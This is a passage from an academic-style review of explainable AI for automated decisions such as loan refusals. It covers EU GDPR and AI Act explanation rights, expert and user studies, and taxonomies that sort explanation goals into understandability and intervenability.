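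So the lender's income counterfactual might satisfy the duty to explain without revealing the wrong debt. The Court held that the right to check one's data comes from the general right of access in Article 15, not from the clause about the logic involved, so the applicant should ask for her data as well as an explanation. Once she finds the error, the GDPR gives her a right to have it corrected, but the correction doesn't reverse the refusal. To reverse it, she has to contest the decision, and Article 22 may not help her if a loan officer made it.

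Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers more of these mixed cases. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that the organization using the system must provide the explanation, even when a human is involved. The right applies only to decisions that involve certain high-risk systems and seriously affect a person. It doesn't include a right to a different decision, so the applicant would still need another legal basis to get the refusal changed.

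Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended *Article 113*, but it may have little effect yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), such as credit assessment, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. They include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce Article 86 before then. The GDPR may also change, since proposed changes to it were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case).

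### What experts think explanations should contain

Legal experts have doubts about the explanations that current methods produce. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked GDPR specialists to assess explanations of refused loans in the role of a bank's legal consultant. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Each participant saw SHAP attributions for the whole model, plus two of three kinds of explanation for a single customer: SHAP attributions, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules for refusal and approval.

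The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, lacking in information and unsuitable for exercising rights. They were most negative about the attributions for the whole model. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy", because they showed the customer how to improve her chances, but did not help assess discrimination.

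Another expert valued the table of counterfactuals because it let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. The table showed the customer's recorded data next to the alternatives, and a wrong debt would show up in the recorded data. One expert said of the SHAP attributions that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The right to contest does not depend on understanding the explanation, but a customer who doesn't understand it will seldom know what to write.

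With so few participants, and only six who rated the counterfactuals, small majorities are weak evidence. The more useful finding is that the experts wanted plain text to go with the charts, and wanted reasons that would show whether the decision was lawful.

Schmude and colleagues found a similar demand when they interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*. They recruited the experts partly through their own networks. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into categories of their own. They often put the cards about explanation in a single pile, while the cards about contesting ended up in several, with labels such as control, appeals, rectification, judicial remedies and auditing. The experts then discussed an algorithm that the French welfare agency CAF uses to detect fraud, from the perspectives of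 the agency and of a fictional beneficiary the algorithm had flagged.

Schmude and colleagues draw on these conversations to distinguish descriptive explanations, which describe how a system works, from normative ones, which give the reasons for its decisions and its use. The lender's sum of 16 + 9 − 8 is descriptive. A normative explanation would name the people who chose the weights behind that sum and give their reasons. One expert said that a descriptive explanation doesn't show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

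They also distinguish individual from collective contestation. The applicant with the wrong debt can act alone, because the lender misapplied its own rule. A mother whom the formula penalizes for years spent raising children has a correctly calculated score, so an individual review would uphold the lender's refusal. She would do better to join others in challenging the formula, for instance in a class action. The experts thought this route was underexplored in EU law. People can also go to an ombudsperson or a mediator instead of a court.

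The experts doubted that individual explanations and complaints could do much against a system designed to impose sanctions, or one that disproportionately targets vulnerable people. They also worried that institutions that handled explanations and complaints properly would receive more complaints than they could manage. Explanations might reduce that burden, since someone who learns that an unwelcome decision was acceptable may decide not to contest it. An explanation that serves contestability well can therefore lead to fewer challenges, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of its success.

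### When the explainer's interests oppose the recipient's

Bordt and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* because the giver and the recipient of an explanation can have conflicting interests. Developers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue wants one that the customer can't use against it. Post-hoc methods offer many explanations for the same decision, so the bank can choose one that suits it without lying.

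The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model, and often the data the method compares the customer against. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they switched to another type of model that made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals still worked. In a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ considerably even when the predictions matched. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't show that the bank picked the wrong one.

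The choice of comparison data matters even for the lender's simple formula. Compared with the average applicant, who owes 8 thousand, her recorded debt of 10 thousand contributes −0.8 × (10 − 8) = −1.6. If the lender compared her with a group who owed 12 thousand on average, the same debt would contribute −0.8 × (10 − 12) = +1.6. The incorrect debt figure would then appear to help her application, even though the arithmetic was correct.

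Having an examiner check the explanations would not help either. She would need to query the model to check them, and with that access she could test the decisions themselves for discrimination. As Bordt and colleagues put it, "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". This argument is persuasive for an examiner with the time and skill to run such tests, but it applies less well to an applicant, who wants to know about one decision and may not know what to test.

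Huang and Grote's proposal partly answers the objection, because a person who chooses her own queries doesn't depend on the bank's selection. In effect, it gives her a small share of the access that Bordt and colleagues would give an examiner. But the bank still runs the system that answers her, so somebody has to make sure it is the one that made the decision.

Bordt and colleagues suggest inherently interpretable models as another option. They expect that much of their criticism would not apply to these models, though they knew of no research on them in adversarial settings. The loan example only partly supports this view. If the lender published its formula, applicants could calculate their own scores and would not need attributions, but a lender that kept the formula secret and sent out attributions could still choose a flattering comparison.

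The experts State and colleagues consulted were less worried. In the questionnaire they saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer over the explanations, although in the interviews one spoke of "conflicts in many dimensions". Their answers are weak evidence against the objection, since they were playing the role of the bank's consultant and the study assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. Real firms can fall short of that assumption, as CK's case shows. The firm whose assessment had led to her being refused a phone contract gave her information that suggested her credit was very good.

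The objection is weakest when the dispute is about a fact. The lender can choose among many defensible attributions of how much a debt of 10 thousand affected its decision, but whether the applicant owes that amount is a matter of fact. If the lender has to show her the figure and it is wrong, she can prove that with a bank statement.

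## Taxonomies of the effects of explanations on recipients

An applicant who reads a lender's letter explaining her score may understand the score, or only feel that she does. The letter may also reassure her, tire her or discourage her from complaining. These are all effects of the explanation, whether or not the lender intended them. Some researchers have classified such effects by starting from what earlier studies had measured, and others have reasoned from psychology or education.

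### From information to satisfied goals

In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation method such as SHAP provides information, the recipient uses it to understand the system better, and her understanding affects how far her goals are satisfied. If a goal remains unsatisfied, a designer can work backward through these steps to look for the cause. The method may have given poor information, the recipient may not have understood it, or her understanding may not have helped with that particular goal. Circumstances also matter. People under time pressure may understand less from the same explanation, and people tend to want more information after a bad outcome than after a good one, so a refused loan applicant may study attributions that an approved borrower never reads.

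Each goal can be satisfied in two ways. It is *substantially* satisfied if the system really has the property that someone wants, such as fairness. It is *epistemically* satisfied if that person can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has the property. Suppose the applicant wants a fair decision. The formula could be fair without her having any way to know it. Or she could learn that awarding three points for each year in work disadvantages mothers, which would let her judge the formula's fairness without making it any fairer. Similarly, if the lender told her in a letter that it never reviews refusals, she would know that she could not contest the decision, so the goal of contestability would be satisfied epistemically but not substantially.

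Langer and colleagues hold that explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every goal, but to the substantial side of only some. The two sides are closely connected for a user's autonomy, since a loan officer who understands a score can decide more independently whether to follow it. They are only loosely connected for compliance with ethical principles, because a regulator who understands the formula may find a fault in it, but somebody still has to correct it. An explanation contributes to the epistemic side only if it contains the right information. The applicant, for example, can't learn from her own attributions whether the formula disadvantages women.

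The distinction works well for properties of a system but less well for trust. Langer and colleagues argue that understanding a system helps a person judge whether to trust it but may lower her actual trust, which they treat as the substantial side of the goal. Actual trust, however, is a state of the person, and their list describes the goal as "appropriate trust". A loan officer who trusts a faulty formula less has met that goal, so the two sides conflict only for someone who wants more trust whether or not the system deserves it.

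Understanding can also serve one person's goal at another's expense. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra information about an automated system for selecting personnel made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. That result might please a regulator and worry the employer who bought the system.

Most of the publications behind the list of goals only asserted that explanations would help. The chain is a conceptual argument, and it leaves out effects that don't depend on understanding. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, mentions an experiment in which random heat maps increased people's trust, even though nobody could have learned from them how the model works.

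### What a recipient can learn

The chain treats understanding as a single step, although people can learn different things from an explanation. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann looked for these differences in 222 papers, mostly on human-computer interaction, for *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2021). They collected the questions that researchers expected users to ask, grouped them, and kept adding papers until new ones no longer changed the groups. Their framework covers what users want to know (their mindset), how they find out (their involvement) and what they end up knowing.

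| Part of the framework | Category | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Mindset | Utilitarian: reaching a practical goal | "What would get me a loan next year?" |
| Mindset | Interpretive: making sense of an experience | "Why am I a risk when I have never missed a payment?" |
| Mindset | Critical: raising ethical or legal questions | "Should a lender count years in work at all?" |
| Involvement | Passive: receiving information | Reads the letter |
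| Involvement | Active: giving the system information | Tries other figures in an online tool, or reports a wrong debt |
| Knowledge | Output | Why she got 17 points |
| Knowledge | Process | How the formula weighs income, debt and years in work |
| Knowledge | Interaction | How to report an error |
| Knowledge | Meta | Who chose the weights, and why |

Eiband and colleagues also ask for knowledge to be rigorous, meaning truthful and complete, and relevant to what the person is trying to do. An explanation can have one quality without the other. A full account of how the lender estimated its weights would be rigorous, but it would not help the applicant discover that the lender had recorded the wrong debt.

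Interaction knowledge comes closest to intervenability, but having it does not mean a person can intervene. Active involvement includes both trying out figures in an online tool, which teaches the applicant something but doesn't change the refusal, and pointing out the incorrect debt, which may get the refusal withdrawn. Eiband and colleagues put both in one category because in each case the person gives information to the system. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) uses an even broader category, a "cognitive dimension" that includes how people perceive, understand and act on explanations. It would cover both reading the letter and sending a complaint about it.

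The framework draws on a broad literature, but researchers had not always asked real users before writing down the users' questions. Eiband and colleagues deliberately focus on people who interact with a system and want to use it better. The applicant never uses the lender's scoring system, so she fits the framework only if "user" includes anyone who receives the system's results.

Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022), in *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, grade a person's understanding of an explanation by the three basic levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify levels of learning. At the *knowledge* level, the applicant can recall what a score and a pass mark are. At the *comprehension* level, she can say why 17 points led to a refusal and which changes would have led to approval. At the *application* level, she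 can enter four years in work into a test version of the system, look at the new score and use what she has learned to explain another case. Changing the inputs of a test version doesn't change her file, so all three levels belong under understandability.

The proposed experiment would show a novice and a domain expert the same counterfactual explanation and ask each whether they agree with it.

- If both agree, the explanation is "generalized".
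- If only the expert agrees, it is "specialized", and presumably too sophisticated for the novice.
- If only the novice agrees, it is "invalid".
- If neither agrees, it is "false".

A novice who disagrees gets a lesson on the terms and concepts and a tool for changing the inputs, and may then answer again.

This procedure would go wrong for the applicant whose debt the lender recorded as 10 thousand instead of 5 thousand. According to her letter, she would have been approved with a debt of 6.25 thousand or less. She disagrees with this explanation because she already owes less than that, while the loan officer, who sees only the file, agrees with it. The experimenters would then record a specialized explanation and offer her a lesson, although she is the only person who knows what went wrong. People can also agree with an explanation they haven't understood, which is another reason agreement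 is a poor measure of understanding. Suffian and colleagues report no results, so how often either problem would arise is unclear.

### What researchers measure

In *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI*, Chromik and Schuessler (2020) classify experiments that test explanations on people by their task, participants and design. They distinguish nine goals that a task can have: transparency, scrutability, trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction, effectiveness, efficiency, education and debugging. Scrutability, which lets users tell a system that it is wrong, is the closest to intervenability. Experimenters should choose a test that fits the goal, since a letter meant to educate applicants may do badly in a test of how quickly they can read it.

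Chromik and Schuessler adopt three levels of testing from earlier work. For the lender's letter, researchers would test satisfaction by asking applicants how good they think the letter is. They would test comprehension by asking applicants to predict which new applications the lender would approve. A test of performance measures how well a person and a system do together, which suits a loan officer better than an applicant. The closest equivalent for applicants would be to count how many find an error in their file or later obtain a loan after reading each version of the letter.

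Chromik and Schuessler also describe seven types of task. Participants may, for example, rate an explanation, choose between several, predict an output, work out which inputs would change it, or look for a flaw in the model. None of the tasks involves disputing a decision and waiting for an answer, so an experimenter who chose scrutability as the goal would find no task that fully tests it. Chromik and Schuessler took their categories from earlier proposals and refined them using 34 publications. They call the taxonomy preliminary and acknowledge that its categories overlap and don't cover everything.

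*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences and groups them by what each study measured.

| Group | Typical measures | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ratings of one's own understanding, and tasks that test it | The applicant rates the letter's clarity, then says whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 45, four years in work and a debt of 10 (it would, with 22 points) |
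| Trust | Questionnaires, and how often people follow the system | A loan officer says how far she trusts the score, and researchers count how often she goes along with it |
| Usability | Workload, satisfaction, helpfulness, ease of use, detection of undesired behavior | The applicant reports how tiring the letter was, and researchers check whether she noticed the wrong debt |
| Human-AI collaboration | Quality or speed of decisions that people make with the system's help | The loan officer picks more borrowers who repay |

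Rong and colleagues call understanding the direct goal of explanation, and they separate what people think they understand from what they can show in a test. The results they summarize support this distinction, because explanations mostly improved perceived understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

The usability group is less coherent. It includes workload and satisfaction, but also the detection of bias and wrong decisions. Detecting bias requires a person to assess the system, which is part of understanding it. If a more detailed letter helped applicants find errors but took them twice as long to read, it would improve usability by one measure and reduce it by another. The collaboration group doesn't apply to the applicant, since she makes no decision with the system's help. It is relevant to intervenability when a loan officer overrides a bad score, although measures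 of collaboration usually record only whether the officer's final decisions were right. An officer who never overrode the score might do equally well if the formula were better.

A more recent review has much the same gap. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) coded 65 user studies and grouped the measures of a system under affection, cognition, usability and interpretability. Trust comes under affection, defined as emotional involvement and feelings toward a system. Understandability comes under cognition, but it means how easy people *feel* the system is to understand. An applicant who confidently misread the lender's bar chart would therefore give it a high score for understandability. The review adds separate measures for explanations, which are how useful and how satisfying people find them, and for users' own characteristics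 and behavior. Only 26 of the 65 papers used either measure of the explanation itself.

Mangold and colleagues define 19 concepts that researchers measured, from satisfaction to task performance. None of them is a person's ability to stop, correct or challenge a system. This may be partly due to their method. They left out any concept that occurred fewer than five times, and they searched only for papers containing "cognitive load", "trust" or "engagement", so they could have missed a study of appeals that used none of these terms. However, Rong and colleagues searched without such terms and have no group for this ability either, so the gap is probably not just a result of the search.

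### Nudges and boosts

Most of these measures record how people respond while the explanation is in front of them. In *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Franklin (2022) asks whether any effects last, using two concepts from behavioral science, nudges and boosts. A nudge influences behavior by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options or greatly changing the financial incentives, such as enrolling people in a program automatically while letting them opt out. A boost gives people a skill, such as reading statistics, that they can use later and in other situations.

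Franklin considers local attributions and concept-based explanations closer to nudges, because they give a little relevant information at the moment of decision. Global and counterfactual explanations are closer to boosts, because people may learn from them how a system works or when it is likely to err. Suppose the letter says only that years in work counted most against the applicant. That might lead her to wait a year before reapplying. If she also learned the weights, she would know that paying off 1,000 of debt helps as much as earning 2,000 more, and she could use this again when her finances changed.

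Counterfactuals fit the scheme less neatly. The letter's statement that one more year in work would have been enough points the applicant toward a single change, much as a nudge would, and teaches her little about the formula. She would learn more from ten counterfactuals she chose herself. Whether counterfactuals act as a boost thus seems to depend on how many a person sees and what she does with them. The boundary between nudges and boosts is also unclear for attributions, which Franklin compares to a kind of nudge that discloses information and is meant to educate.

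Franklin also proposes an experiment in which doctors would look for pneumonia in X-rays in one of four groups: without AI, with AI alone, with AI and a local explanation, or with AI and a global explanation. Two weeks later, all of them would do the task again without any help. Suppose doctors find 70% of cases unaided and 85% with AI and explanations. If they still find 84% after two weeks, they have learned something, but if they fall back to 70%, the help improved their performance only while they had it.

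Franklin writes that finding no difference between the two sessions would suggest increased capability. That holds only if the AI had improved performance. Doctors who found 70% of cases both with and without the AI would also show no difference, yet they would have learned nothing. Comparing them with the group that never had AI would reveal this. The group with AI but no explanations is equally important, since doctors may learn from the AI's answers alone. In a similar test for the applicant, researchers would take away the letter, give her a new set of finances and ask her which change would bring approval. The argument is conceptual, and Franklin reports no data from either test.

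A boost increases understandability because it leaves a person with an ability. A nudge may change what she does without helping her understand the system or giving her any new means of changing it. Nudges are therefore close to persuasion, which can also harm people. Franklin mentions explanation methods that were designed to mislead and raised experts' trust. "Sludge" is friction that discourages people from acting in their own interest. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, describes similar "dark patterns" in explanations, such as long technical text that makes questioning a system seem too much trouble. If the lender sent the applicant ten pages on its statistical methods, she would still have the right to complain but might be less likely to use it.

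### Whether people want an explanation

An unread explanation has none of these effects on understanding. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies Sharot and Sunstein's psychological theory of why people seek or avoid information. In this theory, a person considers whether the information will help her act (instrumental utility), how it will make her feel (hedonic utility) and whether it will improve her understanding of the world (cognitive utility). She may expect each utility to be positive, zero or negative, and biases can distort all three expectations.

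| Utility | Biases | How they might affect people in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Illusion of control, automation bias | The applicant asks for details that can't help her, or a loan officer skips the attributions because the formula is usually right |
| Hedonic | Unrealistic optimism, impact bias | A borrower ignores a warning because she expects things to go well, or the applicant leaves the letter unopened because she overestimates how much it will upset her |
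| Cognitive | Illusion of knowledge, confirmation bias | The applicant thinks she already knows the reason, or she looks only for evidence that it was her debt |

Most of these biases lead people to read too little, but the illusion of control can lead them to read too much. This is the tendency to overestimate how far one's actions can influence an outcome. According to Beretta and Rinzivillo, an explanation gives a person a stronger sense of understanding, which she mistakes for the ability to intervene, so she overestimates how much the information is worth to her. In their example, a user keeps asking an AI forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome because she believes that knowing the reason will let her reverse it, but the outcome depends on factors she can't influence.

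The applicant could make the same mistake. Suppose the lender has correct records and never reopens a correct refusal. She reads her attributions, feels that she is making progress, and asks for the average applicant's figures, then for the weights, then for the reasons behind them. She may end up understanding the formula better than the loan officer does, but the refusal still stands, and she could have spent the time applying to another lender.

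The illusion involves two separate errors. The first is thinking that one understands more than one does. Chromik's thesis supports this, since participants in two studies, with 40 and 107 people, rated their understanding of attributions lower after tests that required them to use it. The second error is inferring power from understanding, which would be a mistake even if the understanding were perfect. The evidence for this error is only indirect. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) concluded that people wrongly perceived attributions as something they could act on. That isn't quite the same error, because information can be useless for action even when a person has plenty of power.

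Beretta and Rinzivillo's position paper presents no original data. An experimenter could test their claim by giving two groups the same explanation but only one of them a working way to appeal. Both groups would know whether they could appeal. They and others who had received no explanation would rate how much they could influence the decision. If the explanation raised the ratings of people without an appeal, it would have created an illusion of control.

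The applicant could also make the opposite error and assume that nobody can change a computer's decision. She would then have no instrumental reason to open the letter, even if it contained the address for corrections. Beretta and Rinzivillo don't discuss this case, but the theory that people avoid information they think they can't use implies it. A lender could counter both errors by stating at the top of the letter what the applicant can still change and what is final.

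### Understandability, intervenability and the rest

The taxonomies were made for different purposes, so their categories correspond only roughly to understandability and intervenability. The table counts people's ratings of their own understanding as neither, because these ratings measure only how well people feel they understand.

| Taxonomy | Understandability | Intervenability | Neither | Basis |
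|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Understanding, being able to tell whether a goal is met | Human control, where the system really allows it | Acceptance and satisfaction | Goals from over 100 publications, chain from argument |
| Eiband and colleagues | Output, process, interaction and meta knowledge | Active involvement, if a correction takes effect | Mindsets, which are motives and not effects | Coding of 222 papers |
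| Suffian and colleagues | Knowledge, comprehension, application | None | Agreement with an explanation | Argument, with a proposed experiment |
| Chromik and Schuessler | Transparency, education, finding defects | Scrutability | Persuasiveness, satisfaction, efficiency, confidence in the system | Earlier proposals, refined on 34 publications |
| Rong and colleagues | Tested understanding, detection of undesired behavior | Collaboration, if people override wrong outputs | Workload, satisfaction, reported trust, felt understanding | 97 papers with user studies |
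| Mangold and colleagues | Mental models | None | Trust, task load, satisfaction, felt understanding | 65 user studies |
| Franklin | Boosts | None | Nudges | Argument, with a proposed experiment |
| Beretta and Rinzivillo | Cognitive utility | Instrumental utility, if the action changes the system or its decision | Hedonic utility | Argument from psychology |

The taxonomies represent intervenability poorly. Three of the eight have no category for it, and most of the others have one that fits only under a condition. Instrumental utility, for instance, includes the benefit of learning which debt to pay off before reapplying, but that is recourse, not intervention. A likely reason is that these researchers mostly had users in mind. Doctors and loan officers can usually ignore a system's advice, so an experimenter can assume they have this power and measure how well they use it, whereas a refused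 applicant may have no such power.

The effects that fit neither group are emotion, mental effort and persuasion, but they can still determine whether an explanation achieves anything. A letter may exhaust the applicant so much that she cannot understand it, or soothe her so much that she does not dispute an incorrect debt.

Even the taxonomies based on data take their categories from publications rather than from observations of what recipients do with explanations. Their counts therefore show how often researchers studied an effect, not how often explanations produce it. In the review by Rong and colleagues, for example, 31 papers measured trust and only five measured workload.

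## The argument for two groups, and other ways of classifying purposes

A division of the goals of explanation into understandability and intervenability is complete only if every goal fits into one of these two groups. The argument that they all do is as follows.

1. An explanation serves a goal only through its effects on the recipient.
2. Each of these effects changes what the recipient grasps or what she can do.
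3. A goal belongs to the group that matches the effects through which explanations serve it.
4. Therefore every goal of explanation belongs under understandability, intervenability or both.

The conclusion depends on premise (3), the one about labels, which is easy to overlook. Fairness is a property of the lender's decisions, so it would not be a kind of understanding even if explanations promoted it only by helping a supervisor grasp the formula. Premise (3) still puts fairness under understandability, because the explanation contributes to fairness through understanding. This is a convention, so it can be inconvenient but can hardly be false.

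The division into two groups has no established source, though several writers come close to it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, want AI systems that make clear which factors caused an action and that permit effective control, but these are requirements for a system rather than a classification of what explanations are for. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* divides interpretability into understandability, actionability and generalizability, but its actionable explanations are guidelines for reaching a desired outcome, which is closer to recourse. Floridi and colleagues, whom Cheon discusses, divide "explicability" into intelligibility (how does it work?) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?), but a refused applicant could know both answers and still have no way to get the decision changed.

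### Explanations that nobody reads

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility matters only as far as it supports or frustrates people's goals. They use the term for the whole family of properties that includes explainability and understandability. On this view, someone who can achieve everything she wants with a black box has no reason to ask for a different system. If they are right, explanations are not valuable in themselves and can serve a purpose only by affecting someone.

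Premise (1) is harder to defend when an explanation works by influencing the person who gives it. Suppose the lender considers adding applicants' postcodes to its formula, then drops the idea because it would have to mention postcodes in its letters. Applicants benefit even if they never open a letter. But the lender probably wouldn't have worried about the letters unless it expected some readers to understand them and object. The benefit therefore still depends on effects on recipients, though the lender anticipated and avoided those effects.

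Respect is harder to accommodate. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, some participants saw an explanation as a mark of respect, and a lender that sends a clear letter has shown this respect even if the applicant throws the letter away. One could reply that the lender respects her by giving her the chance to understand, since a page of random numbers would show no respect. This is probably right, but it changes the premise, which must now cover the effects an explanation makes possible as well as those it actually has.

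The recipient may also be software. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) includes AI agents among those that may require explanations from AI systems. A broker's software agent, for example, might read the lender's letters and use them to choose which applications to send. It is debatable whether such software understands anything, but researchers don't have to settle that question to test whether it predicts the lender's decisions, which is the kind of ability that Speith and colleagues describe.

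### Comfort, recourse and bad choices

Premise (2) is false as stated, because explanations also change how people feel. The 2025 thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* observes that an explanation's persuasiveness may matter more than its truth to a designer who wants to build trust. In an earlier experiment, for example, random heat maps increased people's trust.

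A defender could stretch the word "grasp" to cover any change of mind. Premise (2) would then be almost impossible to refute, but the first group would no longer separate an applicant who understands her refusal from one who merely feels soothed by the letter. A better defense restricts the premise to effects that designers ought to aim at. Reassurance would count when it comes from understanding, for instance when the applicant learns that her nationality played no part in the decision. The argument then recommends goals instead of describing all the effects that explanations have. This recommendation is open to dispute, because comfort seems a legitimate goal when a doctor gives a true but very simple explanation to calm a frightened patient who can't follow the details.

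There is also a gap between premise (2) and the conclusion, because "what she can do" is broader than intervenability. An applicant who learns how much debt to pay off can do something she couldn't do before, but the formula and the refusal stay the same. Recourse therefore satisfies the premise without fitting the second group. The simplest repair is to count the explanation's contribution to recourse as understanding, because the letter only helps her work out what to change, and she still has to get the money from somewhere else.

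Even with this repair, the argument leaves out what people do after receiving an explanation. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) distinguishes an epistemic role of explanations, which is to help users understand a model, from a strategic role, which is to guide them toward beneficial actions. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still lead someone to make a costly change that doesn't help. Suppose the letter correctly states that 7.5 thousand more income would have been enough. The applicant borrows 4 thousand for a training course, which raises her income by that amount but leaves her years in work at three. Her new score is 19 + 9 − 11.2 = 16.8, slightly lower than before. She understood the statement and was free to act on it, so a designer who checked only those two things would have missed the harm.

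A final objection to premise (2) is that its two halves overlap. Speith and colleagues treat understanding as a set of abilities, and Buschmeier and colleagues count enabledness, or knowing how to do something, as a form of understanding. The overlap doesn't make the argument invalid, because the conclusion allows a goal to belong to both groups. But if nearly every goal belongs to both, a designer learns very little from the division. How many goals belong to both depends on whether people can intervene without understanding.

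### When intervention needs understanding

*Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, holds that people can intervene only if they understand how a model functions and the reasoning behind its decisions. *Two Means to an End Goal* makes the similar but more modest claim that explanations provide the information people need to contest a decision. Cheon illustrates the point with a doctor whose diagnostic system predicts skin cancer without giving reasons. If she doesn't know how the system works or when to rely on it, she may be unable to decide whether to accept its answer, even if the system is more accurate than she is.

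This is too strong as a general rule. The doctor can ignore the prediction without knowing how the system works, just as a driver can stop an automatic parking maneuver. How much people need to understand depends on the intervention. To correct a wrong debt figure, the applicant needs to know only that figure and where to send her bank statement, but to argue that the formula disadvantages mothers, she needs to know how it treats years in work and how it has scored many other people.

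The person who intervenes doesn't have to be the one who understands the explanation. If the applicant can't read the language of the letter, she can take it to a debt adviser, who notices that the lender has recorded 10 thousand instead of 5 thousand. The letter has made it easier for her to get the refusal withdrawn, although she understood none of it. Understandability and intervenability are both defined relative to the recipient, and here only the adviser had to understand the letter.

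People can also gain understanding by intervening, as when they change a setting to see what happens. Herrmann adds that an intervention creates a new need for understanding, because everyone affected by the change should be able to comprehend it, not just the person who made it. If a loan officer lowers the pass mark for a month without telling her colleagues, they may conclude from the next few approvals that the formula is faulty.

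Many interventions thus require understandability, so in that sense it does not compete with intervenability. In practice, though, an organization can offer one in place of the other. A lender with a limited budget might spend it on more detailed refusal letters and have no staff left to reconsider a refusal. *A cold, technical decision-maker* reports a growing recognition that people often want transparency and explainability so that they can challenge a decision, and that neither supports this well enough.

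Goals such as contestability therefore normally belong to both groups. An explanation is information, so it can extend what people are able to do almost only by changing what somebody knows. The authority, time and working channel that people need in order to act have to come from elsewhere. Placing a goal under intervenability then mainly indicates that a good explanation won't be enough to reach it.

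### Other ways to divide the goals

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and learn how to get a better one. Understanding and contesting match the two groups. Learning how to get a better decision is recourse, which has to count as part of understandability in the repaired argument. Keeping recourse separate is useful in practice because contesting a refusal and reapplying require different information. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) found that few papers other than Wachter and colleagues' had proposed helping people contest decisions as a goal of explanation. Huang and Grote keep contestability and recourse but replace understanding with justifying a model's use. They don't claim that their list is exhaustive.

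*Tell me more* (2024), a paper on explanations given in conversation, distinguishes five intentions that users may have. They may want to understand how well a system performs (effectiveness), how it reaches decisions (transparency), whether it follows laws and principles (compliance), where its defects are (debugging), or what to do about its output, possibly to change it (actionability). The paper treats even actionability as something the user wants to understand, so by this classification a user who learns what to do has achieved her purpose, even if she isn't allowed to do it.

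#### Trust for some, autonomy for others

In Cheon's classification, explanations should give warranted trust to those who receive decisions and protect the autonomy of those who make decisions with a system's help. Cheon holds that explanations are necessary only when an opaque system threatens either warranted trust or people's control over its use. Similarly, nobody needs to know how a pill works if it is demonstrably safe and effective and people know when to take it. Cheon also treats the duty to make algorithms explicable as a *prima facie* duty, which means that other duties can outweigh it. An emergency service, for example, may have no time to wait for a detailed explanation.

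Robbins, whom Cheon criticizes, thinks the purpose of explanations is meaningful human control, so they should go only to the people who use a system to make decisions. He also uses a refused loan as an example. An applicant who learns that her debt was too high relative to her income can't tell whether this is a proper ground for refusal unless she knows something about lending. Cheon replies that control isn't the only purpose, and that the applicant may need an explanation to make this judgment even if it isn't enough by itself. In some cases there is a simpler reply, since an applicant doesn't need to know anything about lending to see that the lender recorded her debt wrongly.

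This applicant is also a problem for Cheon's own division. She wants the lender to withdraw its refusal. Trusting the decision wouldn't help her, because it was wrong, and neither would the autonomy of decision-makers, because she isn't the one deciding. Cheon observes that Robbins mentions the ability to contest decisions only in a footnote and doesn't follow it up, but neither of Cheon's two goals has an obvious place for it. Dividing purposes into understandability and intervenability works better here because neither group is limited to one class of recipient.

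#### Understanding sorted by what people can change

Zhou and Danks start from people's goals and arrive at three kinds of intelligibility.

- People whom a system affects can usually change only its inputs. They need *difference-making* intelligibility, which tells them how the output would have differed if the inputs had.
- Users decide when to rely on a system. They need *function-based* intelligibility, which covers what the system is supposed to do and under what conditions it does it well.
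- Engineers change the system itself. They need *causal-process* intelligibility, which covers its internal workings.

A person can know how a system's inputs relate to its outputs without knowing the process between them. Zhou and Danks give the function x² − y² as an example. Given 7 and 3, a computer could square both numbers and subtract (49 − 9 = 40), or it could multiply their sum by their difference (10 × 4 = 40). Someone affected by the result doesn't need to know which method the computer uses, but an engineer who wants to speed up the calculation does.

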